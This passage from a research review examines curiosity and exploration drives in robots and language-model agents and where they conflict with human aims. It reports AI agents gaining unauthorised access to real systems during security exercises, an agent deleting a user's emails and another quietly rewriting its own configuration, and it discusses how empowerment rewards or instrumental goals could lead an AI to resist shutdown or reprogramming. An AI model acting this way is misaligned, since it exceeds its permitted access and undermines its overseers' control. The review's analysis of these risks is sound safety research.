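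With a purpose, the robot did significantly better on the relevant cube. It learned to pick the cube up and place it in a box, which the other two agents had not begun to learn. It also improved at pushing, although neither of the added rewards was for pushing. It did somewhat worse on the irrelevant cube, as one would expect with limited time. If its owner switches from blue objects to green ones, the robot will therefore have had less relevant practice than one without a purpose.

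The evidence is thin. Each version of the system had only three training runs (nine for plain LEXA), all in simulation. The lifting reward also includes hints about how to pick up a cube, so it may account for much of the success with the boxes. Choosing the blue cube for a purpose about blue objects is easy for a language model, and working out which objects in a kitchen matter for "help me look after my father" would be a much harder test.

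In *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning* (2025), Morelli, Romero and colleagues instead get the relevant goals from the robot's experience. They started with H-GRAIL, which Baldassarre and Santucci describe in *H-GRAIL* (2025) as a system that discovers its own goals and learns the skills to reach them while its surroundings change. Morelli and colleagues added a bias towards goals that share features with states the user has already rewarded. If the user had rewarded the robot for a cup in the sink, the robot would become more likely to practise putting a bowl there, even before a bowl had earned any reward.

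In tests in a two-dimensional grid world and on a real robot, the system with the bias collected more of the rewards that mattered to the user than the same system without it, especially when there were many distracting goals. It could still discover things for itself. Some improvement was to be expected, since the system without the bias had no information about what the user wanted. The physical test is still valuable because similarity is harder to define on a real table than in a grid. This kind of bias also depends on the robot noticing the features that matter to people. For example, a paper document may look a lot like the waste paper that the owner was pleased to see in the bin, so the robot might throw it away.

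### When is the remaining misalignment acceptable?

All these methods leave some chance that the robot misreads a purpose or ranks it wrongly. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can't be avoided and that designers should stop treating maximum alignment as the goal. Duro and Santucci, who helped develop the purpose framework, also co-wrote this paper.

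Van Lier and colleagues begin with two ways of aligning a robot. Designers could build a machine that makes moral choices for itself, but that may require something like consciousness, and such a machine might not share human values anyway. Or they could give the robot a set of values and rules for prioritising them. The researchers see four obstacles to this second approach. Someone has to choose the values on behalf of everyone else. A short list leaves too much room for interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time. Designers may also be unable to encode all the background assumptions and exceptions.

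They conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice. These obstacles don't rule out full alignment for every narrow purpose, since a robot that sorts cylinders of two colours on one table might pass the triangular test exactly. The conclusion is much more convincing for an open-ended robot that has to respect many people's values in unforeseen places.

Van Lier and colleagues also point out that a closely aligned robot may still do something unacceptable. They propose judging the residual risk, which is the potential for harm that remains after all safety measures. It is acceptable only under three conditions:

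- The risk is limited. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, who is exposed, whether the harm can be reversed and whether small risks add up.
- The risk is justified. A low risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users who had no say in it.
- The judgment can change as people learn more about how the robot behaves and how they use it.

A softmax never gives any option a probability of zero, so small risks add up quickly. If a robot makes 1,000 choices a day, an option with a 0.03% chance each time has roughly a one in four chance of being chosen at least once that day. A robot that recharged at that rate would run out of power, and the rate is far too high for any dangerous action.

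To meet the three conditions, the paper proposes introducing robots in four stages. Developers first make the robot reliable and make sure its appearance does not suggest abilities it lacks. Experts then decide where it can be used, and may require changes to the robot or the place. Next, the robot works in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where several people oversee it and find out which learned behaviours are useful and which to phase out. This sets a boundary on what the robot may learn. In the final stage, it would adapt to a private owner, but only within that boundary. In the kitchen, an owner could raise the priority of clearing the table but could not teach the robot to do it in a way that was ruled out in earlier trials.

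Nobody has yet tested this process. ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots* page lists demonstrations planned by the European project that funded much of this research from October 2022 to September 2026. They cover farming and food, educational entertainment, and industry and retail, which would suit the organisational stage. Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages, what laws would make companies follow them, and what would have to change for systems with a less tangible body, such as those built on language models.

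## Do language-model agents have a drive to explore that competes with their tasks?

A robot explores out of curiosity because its designer gave it a reward for novelty, surprise or learning. Most agents built on language models have no such reward. The language model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes an action, such as a computer command, and then reads the result. These agents open files, search the web and run experiments, but perhaps only because the task requires it, in which case they have no separate drive to explore that could compete with the task.

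### Five conditions for curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents vary their output without seeking information. While an agent works, its language model is a fixed function that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word. A developer can make the choice of words more random, generate many answers and keep the best, or add retrieved documents to the text. These methods change the function's input or how the agent samples from its output, but they don't change the function itself.

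Their example is an agent that investigates a new material. An agent that merely samples would generate varied hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious one would predict what each experiment should show under each hypothesis, run the most informative experiment and revise its hypotheses. From this they derive five conditions:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
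2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context, which is the text the model can read at once.
5. It decides for itself what is worth investigating.

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject that someone else has set, and one that also meets the fifth has open-ended curiosity. To test the third condition, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering the agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one. To test the fourth, they suggest clearing its context and checking that its predictions stay accurate with its stored notes but not without them.

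An agent can store what it learns without having a drive to explore. The Voyager agent builds up a library of code for skills it has learned, but it has no component that predicts how its environment will respond, so it can't choose actions to improve such predictions.

One reply is that a language model does learn while it works, because its predictions become more accurate as observations accumulate in its context. Some researchers describe this in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that it can meet the first two conditions, but they argue that it fails the third, because the task still determines what the agent does next, and the fourth, because the improvement is lost when the observations leave the context. They cite *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, which trained a policy to seek whatever most improved a fixed model's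 in-context predictions. The method worked only when the agent's actions did not change the environment.

The fixed function is the weaker part of their argument, because a fixed function of everything seen so far can still choose the most informative experiment next. An agent that saves its conclusions to a file could also pass the test for the fourth condition. They also say that when the relevant computation may happen inside a network, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that the system lacks it. That conclusion seems to fit most language-model agents better than the claim that they do not explore out of curiosity.

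An agent can also explore well without meeting the third condition. A Bayes-adaptive planner gathers information whenever that helps its task, but it would be indifferent between two actions of equal value to the task. Such an agent would be ideal for someone assigning a task, because its exploration never competes with the task.

If developers did add a separate drive to explore, they would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the agent's assigned task. Amayuelas and colleagues list this as an open problem for agents that act through language and software tools. Tuning a fixed weight is already unreliable in Atari, where the best value differs from game to game. An agent that takes any request a user can type faces much more varied tasks, often with no score to tune the weight against.

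### Agents that overlook a planted solution

Without a separate drive, an agent might explore too little even for its own task. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing complete solutions where agents would come across them in Terminal-Bench (varied command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) and AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps). In the first two, the solution was a script in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

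The experiment used three models, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Command A Reasoning, with ten attempts at each task. Opening the file or calling the command was enough for an agent to count as using the solution.

| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
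| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The agents would have succeeded much more often if they had looked for the planted solutions. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 44.5% of attempts without a planted solution and 55.9% with one. When the researchers told it to find and run the solution file, it succeeded in 81.7%.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 11% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at every setting. Agents given a dedicated file-editing tool repaired more software but used the planted solution less often, perhaps because they started editing without first looking around.

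The prompt also affected how often agents used the planted solution. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used it in 23% of Terminal-Bench attempts. When the prompt required the model to investigate every file it discovered, the rate rose to 37%. Its success on the ordinary version of the tasks, which had no planted solution, also rose, from 40.0% to 44.5%, so in this test more exploration did not come at the expense of the task.

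### Lack of curiosity or restraint?

Ignoring a planted answer can be good behaviour, as it is for a student who finds the answer sheet before an exam. Developers generally don't want agents to cheat, and an agent might ignore the answer because it was trained not to take shortcuts.

Engländer and colleagues looked for signs of such a drive in the agents' written reasoning. They had GLM-4.7 classify the attempts in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 itself saw the solution but did not use it. The agent never expressed suspicion that the solution was a trap, and it stated a preference for its own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts, depending on the model and the tasks. In most of these attempts, it either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it and moved on.

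This evidence is incomplete because models don't always write down what influences them. Training could have taught a model to ignore suspicious files without mentioning them. The researchers also added a message, just after the agent found the file, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Use of the file rose from 37% to 53%, but either explanation would account for the increase, since the message could have drawn the agent's attention to the file or suggested that using it was allowed.

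Two other details make it less likely that agents on Terminal-Bench were deliberately avoiding the solution file. The 37% comes from agents whose instructions told them to investigate every file they found, so they had permission to open it. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README, a standard name for introductory notes, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of attempts. If the agent had been avoiding files that looked like solutions, it should have opened this harmless-looking one much more often. The agents probably failed to notice that the file mattered.

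The AppWorld result is harder to interpret because the command was openly labelled as a solution and the researchers did not try a neutral name there. A better test would be to plant help that clearly isn't cheating, such as a colleague's note about the cause of a fault, and tell half of the agents that they may use anything they find.

The three models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer agents may notice more. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of additional training to make their agents more attentive, but none worked.

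### What agents do without a task

If agents had a hidden drive to explore, it might show when they have nothing else to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle the agent wrote a note to itself, which it received at the start of the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it could not browse the web or run code. The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

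| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One o3 agent spent its run inventing an algorithm inspired by ants that leave warning scents, writing code for it and then checking the code for mistakes. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and designed a second experiment.

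This is weak evidence of a drive to explore, because the agents were instructed to explore. The instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and left it to choose what to explore. The models' preferences for certain subjects are more interesting. Szeider attributes them to training and suggests that they might matter when a working agent is idle or its task is unclear. With only three runs per model, the consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus could be partly luck. It could also come from settings that limited variation between runs, although Grok had the least random setting and still showed all three patterns.

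No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents could do little except write.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, tools to read and write files and told it to set its own tasks. The paper describes what the model did but doesn't give the number of runs. The model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter and several programs that check for special kinds of number. These are common programming exercises that probably appeared many times in its training data. It often repeated a task because it had not recorded that the task was done.

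The model looked through its files only when its instructions encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. If a person commented on its choice of tasks, it adjusted the next one, but it didn't save the comment and soon went back to choosing tasks as it had before.

This agent was also unusual in how it handled a user's task, which it could refine, change or replace with one of its own. The language model made that decision with no stated priority for the user's wishes. Nachkov and colleagues don't report how often it replaced a request, so it is unclear whether its own goals competed with the user's. They conclude that models would need training to become good at choosing goals. MAGELLAN and OMNI add learning progress as an explicit rule for choosing among goals, so they don't rely on a model's untrained tendencies.

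### A curiosity bonus for reasoning models

Some developers add a curiosity reward, but they use it when training the language model, not while the agent works. Many reasoning models learn by answering questions that a program can mark, such as maths problems. These models tend to settle early on a few ways of answering and stop trying others. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) counters this with a bonus for answers to which the model assigns a low probability.

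Let $q$ be the question and $o_1,\dots,o_T$ the pieces of text, called tokens, that make up the answer. The model's average surprise at its own answer is

$$B=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t}),$$

and the total reward is

$$r=r_{\text{correct}}+\omega\,\min\left(\frac{|r_{\text{correct}}|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\right).$$

The reward for correctness, $r_{\text{correct}}$, is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The weight $\omega$ falls during training. Dai and colleagues set $\kappa=3$ and $\alpha=1$, so with $\omega=1$ the bonus cannot exceed a third of the reward for correctness.

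If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11, and a right answer earns 1.11. At a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 0.69, but the bonus is capped at 0.33, so a right answer earns 1.33 and a wrong one earns −0.67. With this cap, a wrong answer always earns less than a right one, however unusual it is. The agent in the corridor, by contrast, could keep collecting small bonuses until they exceeded the reward for the task.

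The cap protects less when all the answers to a question are wrong. The training method, GRPO, generates eight answers to each question and rescales their rewards using the group's average and spread. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward for correctness, so any differences come from the bonus. Rescaling enlarges those differences, and the model learns to favour the wrong answers it was least sure of. That may help it leave a mistaken approach early in training, but it is a bad thing to keep teaching the model.

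Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of maths problems. Its average score depended on how they reduced the weight:

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---:|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls steadily | 48.7 |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

A constant bonus did not improve results on average. The best schedule added 2.4 points overall and about 2.5 on each of two sets of 30 competition problems, which is less than one extra problem per set. The bonus also kept the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. Without it, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

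A second bonus rewarded disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer was going. Its best version, which did not reduce the bonus's weight, raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6 when added to a different training method.

Amayuelas and colleagues do not count the first bonus as curiosity, because it measures how unusual the model's own text is, not what the model has learned about its surroundings. The method is still a clear example of arbitration, with a cap that protects the task and a schedule that removes the bonus. After training, the model is no longer rewarded for surprising answers, so a user's task competes only with any habits the model learned from the bonus.

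### Agents that act to learn

Two systems do choose actions by what they expect to learn. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) uses a text game in which water makes plants grow and grown plants feed animals. One language model predicts what each action will do, using a list of hypotheses in its prompt, and a second rewrites the hypotheses to fit the latest evidence. A small neural network, not a language model, collects that evidence by moving around the game, and its only reward is the first model's prediction error.

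Levy and colleagues scored the predictions over all of training, with 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for no improvement over a model without hypotheses. Predictions about growing the largest animals scored 0.60 when prediction error guided exploration, 0.40 with random actions and 0.08 with learning progress. Learning progress usually resists distraction better, but here its estimates for individual events were too noisy, and the network mostly collected evidence about walking up to objects. Grouping similar events by hand raised the score for learning progress to 0.49. Prediction error also had an advantage it would lose elsewhere, because the hardest events to predict in this game were also the ones most worth learning about.

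Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, apply a similar idea to scientific data. Their system receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, then writes and runs code to test it. The system asks the model whether the hypothesis is true, several times before the model sees the result and several times after. If 8 of 10 answers are "true" beforehand and 1 of 10 afterwards, the system's estimate of the model's belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the finding counts as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 0.5. A search algorithm then proposes more hypotheses that build on surprising findings, while still trying some neglected lines of inquiry.

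With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, the system made 5–29% more discoveries that counted as surprising than other search methods did. People with postgraduate degrees in science or engineering also judged about two-thirds of a sample of them surprising. But the findings were no more useful. Their average usefulness rating was 0.79, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 when the search followed the model's own ratings of how surprising, interesting or useful a finding was.

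Amayuelas and colleagues accept that WorldLLM meets their first four conditions and say that AutoDiscovery comes closest to meeting the fifth, although people still choose its datasets. Both systems show that expected learning can direct a system built on language models. But neither had an assigned task with a separate reward, so neither is a test of whether expected learning would pull such a system away from what a user asked for.

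### Harm from pursuing the task too hard

The clearest reports so far of harm from language-model agents involve agents pursuing their assigned tasks rather than acting out of curiosity. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left them connected.

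In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After re-running parts of the exercises with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. They tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm while narrowly pursuing the task. The company found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

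The developer is reporting on its own models here, and it examined the fourth incident in less depth than the others. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. The finding that the models had no other goals also rests partly on their written reasoning, which the same assessment shows can be misleading. Still, the models kept working on the exercises they had been given, which fits excessive pursuit of a task better than curiosity.

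Setting the weight on curiosity to zero would not have prevented these incidents, and more interest in the surroundings might have helped. One model spent a long time checking whether its environment was real and stopped when it realised the environment was real, although in most re-runs it carried on. None of the instructions for the exercises specified which systems the models were allowed to attack, and no balance between curiosity and the task can supply that information.

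## When does exploration work against what people want?

The agents in those security exercises did harm by pursuing an assigned task too aggressively. Exploration can also do harm directly. An agent may take an action that nobody can undo, or keep producing new behaviour when people have no fixed objective to check it against. A curiosity reward that helped during training may leave an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake. A reward for influence may give an agent an incentive to resist limits. The evidence for these dangers ranges from a mathematical proof to arguments about machines that nobody has built.

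### Trying everything includes the fatal things

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from every mistake, because some policy can always get it from any state to any other. This assumption fails in a kitchen, where an agent can't undo breaking a glass. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped the assumption and proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that explores thoroughly will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

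Their main theorem covers agents that eventually do as well as possible in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Let $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_t$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)$ be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

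$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)\to 0 .$$

This standard is less demanding than it looks, because it compares the agent only with what is still achievable from its current situation. For example, an agent that has fallen down a well only has to do the best it can from inside the well.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's actual environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward for ever. Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable machine in the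 real world would normally have some way to destroy itself.

The proof depends on the agent having to try everything:

1. Suppose the agent has pressed an unmarked switch ten times, gained nothing and stopped pressing it.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward for ever after the eleventh press.
3. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, so it must press the switch again. The same argument applies after a hundred presses or a million.
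4. If each press has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding it through $n$ presses is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a boy if he could fly by jumping off something high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to try it.

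The same proof applies to events other than the agent's destruction. For example, a household robot of this kind would eventually start a house fire unless something made that permanently impossible.

The theorem does not cover every agent that explores. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward, so it can decide to stop. In an example from the paper, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50% chance that it will never give a reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying the second button on the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the agent becomes almost certain that the button will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stays with the first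 button. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying the second.

In a simulated 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, Cohen and colleagues tested three agents with guarantees of asymptotic optimality. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points on every later step. The three agents explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent did better by leaving exploration to a mentor that knew where the traps were.

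The theorem has no timescale, and the curious agents in earlier sections aren't guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, so it doesn't predict when a particular robot will break something. It does rule out, as a design goal, an agent that is sure to learn the best behaviour wherever people put it. Agents without that guarantee can still make irreversible changes as they explore. For example, the simulated arm in the REAL experiments learned to push objects off a shelf but never to put them back.

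### No fixed objective to check against

An agent with a fixed reward at least gives people something to compare its behaviour with. In open-ended search, people set up a process that keeps generating new agents, skills or designs, often with no target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe three levels at which such a process can depart from what its designer wants:

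| Level | In biological evolution, if someone had wanted it to produce beneficial intelligence | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective: what the designer wants | Beneficial intelligence | Useful skills and no damage |
| Explicit incentive: what the process favours | Survival and reproduction | Learning progress |
| Agent incentives: what the resulting agents pursue | Hunger, sexual desire, curiosity | Perhaps stacking cups |

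In ordinary training, designers can usually reward what they want directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, they have to guess which incentives will eventually produce something good, so the result can differ more from what they had in mind.

Ecoffet and colleagues point out that human desires once served survival and reproduction but now often work against them. People use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. The researchers don't regard this as simply a failure, because love, justice and much else that people value would disappear if everyone single-mindedly maximised reproduction. A designer of open-ended search might therefore want agents to depart from their explicit incentive, which is what much safety research tries to prevent.

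A thought experiment about two scientific communities illustrates the conflict between creativity and control. One community lets everyone study anything and share every result, so it makes fast progress but also spreads designs for weapons. In the other, a central agency decides who works on what, which prevents some of the harm but also much of the progress. The thought experiment leaves open how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk. Evolution shows that a search can produce agents with aims of their own. But it is a single case in which nobody inspected the products or stopped the process, so we can't infer from it how well a careful designer could control such a search.

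Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that safety checks on such a system go out of date. They write $R_t(A)$ for the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from a future product $A$, such as a new skill. A check fails if, for some later times $t'<t^{*}$ and an acceptable risk $\epsilon$,

$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_t(A_{t^{*}})>\epsilon .$$

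For example, an inspector might approve a robot because the skills it will learn next week look harmless, even though it will later learn to use the stove. In the formula as written, the inspector already expects the later skill to cause unacceptable harm. It is more worrying if the inspector's estimate is wrong, which becomes more likely as the robot's products get harder to predict.

What an open-ended agent produces can be unpredictable without being dangerous. For example, a robot could keep inventing surprising ways to stack cups without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that open-endedness alone doesn't imply a loss of alignment.

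They also say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, so they take their examples from what they consider forerunners. In one report, an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. In another, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither mentions a reward for novelty. The first looks like another case of an agent pursuing its task after losing a restriction. The second is closer to the problem described here, because a safety check on the original configuration would no longer apply to the modified agent.

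### Curiosity that outlasts its use

In *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), Steven Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI with human-level general abilities that learns the way he thinks the brain does. Developers would write a small part that supplies rewards, comparable to pain or hunger, and a much larger part would learn everything else from experience.

Byrnes expects such an AI to need a built-in curiosity drive at first. An AI that knows nothing can't tell that information will be useful, so something has to reward it for looking. Later the drive should be unnecessary. An AI trying to invent a better solar cell will investigate surprises because it has learned that this helps with inventions, and developers could probably switch the drive off. If they leave it on, they are rewarding the AI for satisfying its curiosity, which isn't what they ultimately want from it.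 Byrnes says a curiosity drive makes safety problems worse.

This argument is about a hypothetical AI. It rests on the observations that people value knowledge for its own sake and that curiosity bonuses help agents start learning in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Neither observation shows that an advanced AI would need such a drive or keep it.

Morere and Ramos's Taxi experiment gives some direct evidence that the effects of an exploration bonus can outlast it. Old bonuses kept distorting agents' choices after the researchers had switched exploration off. But those agents only had outdated value estimates, which further training on the task should correct. The experiment is much weaker evidence that an AI could come to value discovery as an end and try to stop its developers from changing that.

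Other writers doubt that an AI has to value curiosity at all. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that a capable AI must notice when it is surprised and work out why, but need not care about doing so for its own sake. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, similarly separates the impulse to investigate from people's enjoyment of investigating. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, since an AI might need a drive for curiosity early in training but not later. An AI that developers reward for every discovery is probably more likely to end up valuing discovery than one that learns to investigate because it helps with a task.

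Removing an AI's drive to explore for its own sake wouldn't make its investigations safe. An AI that seeks information only to build a better solar cell could still run a dangerous experiment if the result would help.

### Influence as a reward

Empowerment rewards an agent for having influence over future states, which gives it a direct reason to keep its options open. Suppose a household robot can reliably reach any of eight places. Its empowerment is $\log_2 8=3$ bits. If the owner locks a door and the robot can reach only four places, its empowerment falls to 2 bits. If the owner switches it off, every choice has the same result and its empowerment is zero. A robot that maximises this reward over time therefore has a reason to stop the owner from locking the door or switching it off, even though the owner has every right to do both.

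An agent can also seek influence without being rewarded for it. Byrnes describes instrumental convergence, the argument that very different long-term goals lead to the same intermediate ones. An AI that wants to cure cancer has reason to gain money and influence and to stop people from reprogramming it, because a reprogrammed AI might not cure cancer. Rewarding empowerment would make influence an end in itself, so the agent would want influence even when it had no use for it. Byrnes says that building an AI that values its own survival as an end in itself is a terrible idea from the standpoint of accident risk.

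There is little evidence from trained agents. In Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world, the agent that sought empowerment never left its starting state, behavior that was more cautious than domineering. But the grid contained nobody who wanted to restrict the agent, so the experiment did not test whether it would resist restriction.

A designer can instead reward the robot for a person's empowerment. If $A^{H}$ is the person's action, the reward becomes

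$$r=\max_{p(a^{H}\mid s)} I(A^{H};S'\mid s).$$

In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed "assistance via empowerment", in which an assistant tries to increase a person's ability to bring about different outcomes. They tested a simplified version with people steering a simulated lunar lander. The assistant doesn't have to guess the person's goal, so it can't act on a wrong guess. It would open a locked cupboard or clear a blocked hallway to give the person more choices. It also has some reason to leave its off switch alone. If the person can bring about four different outcomes and a working off switch adds a fifth, their empowerment rises from 2 bits to about 2.3.

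People sometimes want fewer options. An owner on a diet may ask a robot to lock up the biscuits, and one who is moving may ask it to give away half the plates. A robot designed only to increase its owner's empowerment would have reason to refuse both requests. The measure also ignores how good the options are, so a choice of eight bad meals scores higher than a choice of two good ones. In a home with several people, unlocking the study gives a child more influence and may give a parent less. Increasing human empowerment seems a reasonable default when a robot doesn't know what people want, but not a good reason to overrule what they have told it.

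### Does stronger AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that giving up open-endedness would mean giving up on AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. Such an AI would have to discover things that nobody knows. They doubt anyone could collect a fixed dataset that teaches this, because discovery depends on forming ideas, testing them and using the results to decide what to try next.

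By their definition, a system is open-ended for a particular observer if its products remain both novel and learnable. They are novel if there is always a later product that is harder to predict, and learnable if seeing more past products makes future ones easier to predict. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could learn nothing from the designs.

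The requirement that an open-ended system be learnable partly answers Sheth and colleagues, who use the same definition. Their failed check relies on what the observer knew at one moment, but an observer who keeps watching a learnable system gets better at predicting it. Hughes and colleagues also argue that safety and usefulness largely coincide for open-ended systems, because people can neither supervise nor benefit from a system whose output they can't understand, and such a system is no longer open-ended for them.

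That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a system that outgrew human understanding would lose the label "open-ended" but keep all its abilities. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, and they call it an open problem to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended. They also say that people should not try to build a powerful system that has the problems they list. The paper argues that the risks are worth working on, but it only expresses hope that people can manage them.

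*Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) accepts a similar premise but is less hopeful. It argues that general intelligence needs self-motivation and lifelong learning, which will inevitably make an agent capable of dangerous behaviour, even if its only purpose is to serve people. An agent can have this capability without using it, so this argument too leaves room for limits.

### Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

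When Elon Musk introduced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Fortune (2023) reported. He reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

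Musk defended the idea again in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks without being as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a few more nearly identical robots and lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He presented this as probable, not certain, and said he doesn't expect people to stay in control of AI that is vastly more intelligent than they are. He is therefore claiming that a curious AI would keep people around, not that it would do what they ask.

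Scott Alexander had already responded to the original proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). His first objection is that the plan would be bad even if it worked. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as informative as happiness, or study simulated people because simulations take fewer resources. Once it had learned enough about flourishing humans, it would move on to something else.

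The reward formulas in this report support that last point. None of them includes people's welfare, and most give less reward for what the agent already knows. Under the novelty formula, for example, a robot would get much less reward for visiting its owner again than for looking into a cupboard it had hardly ever opened. Musk is right that such an agent has some reason to preserve a source of new information, but only while that source keeps providing new information.

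Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to train an AI to have this goal. Rewarding behaviour that looks curious could produce many different goals. For example, an AI that sought complexity might behave well in training but later prefer random noise to people, because noise is more complex. Something similar happened on a small scale with the agents that stopped to watch a noisy TV. Their behaviour shows that a plausible formula for curiosity can favour something worthless, but not that a superhuman AI would make the same mistake.

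He adds a practical reason to put instructions first. People can order an AI that follows instructions to be as curious as possible and still tell it to stop if it starts dissecting someone, whereas an AI whose only goal is to satisfy its curiosity has no reason to obey.

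## Which rules keep exploration within limits people set?

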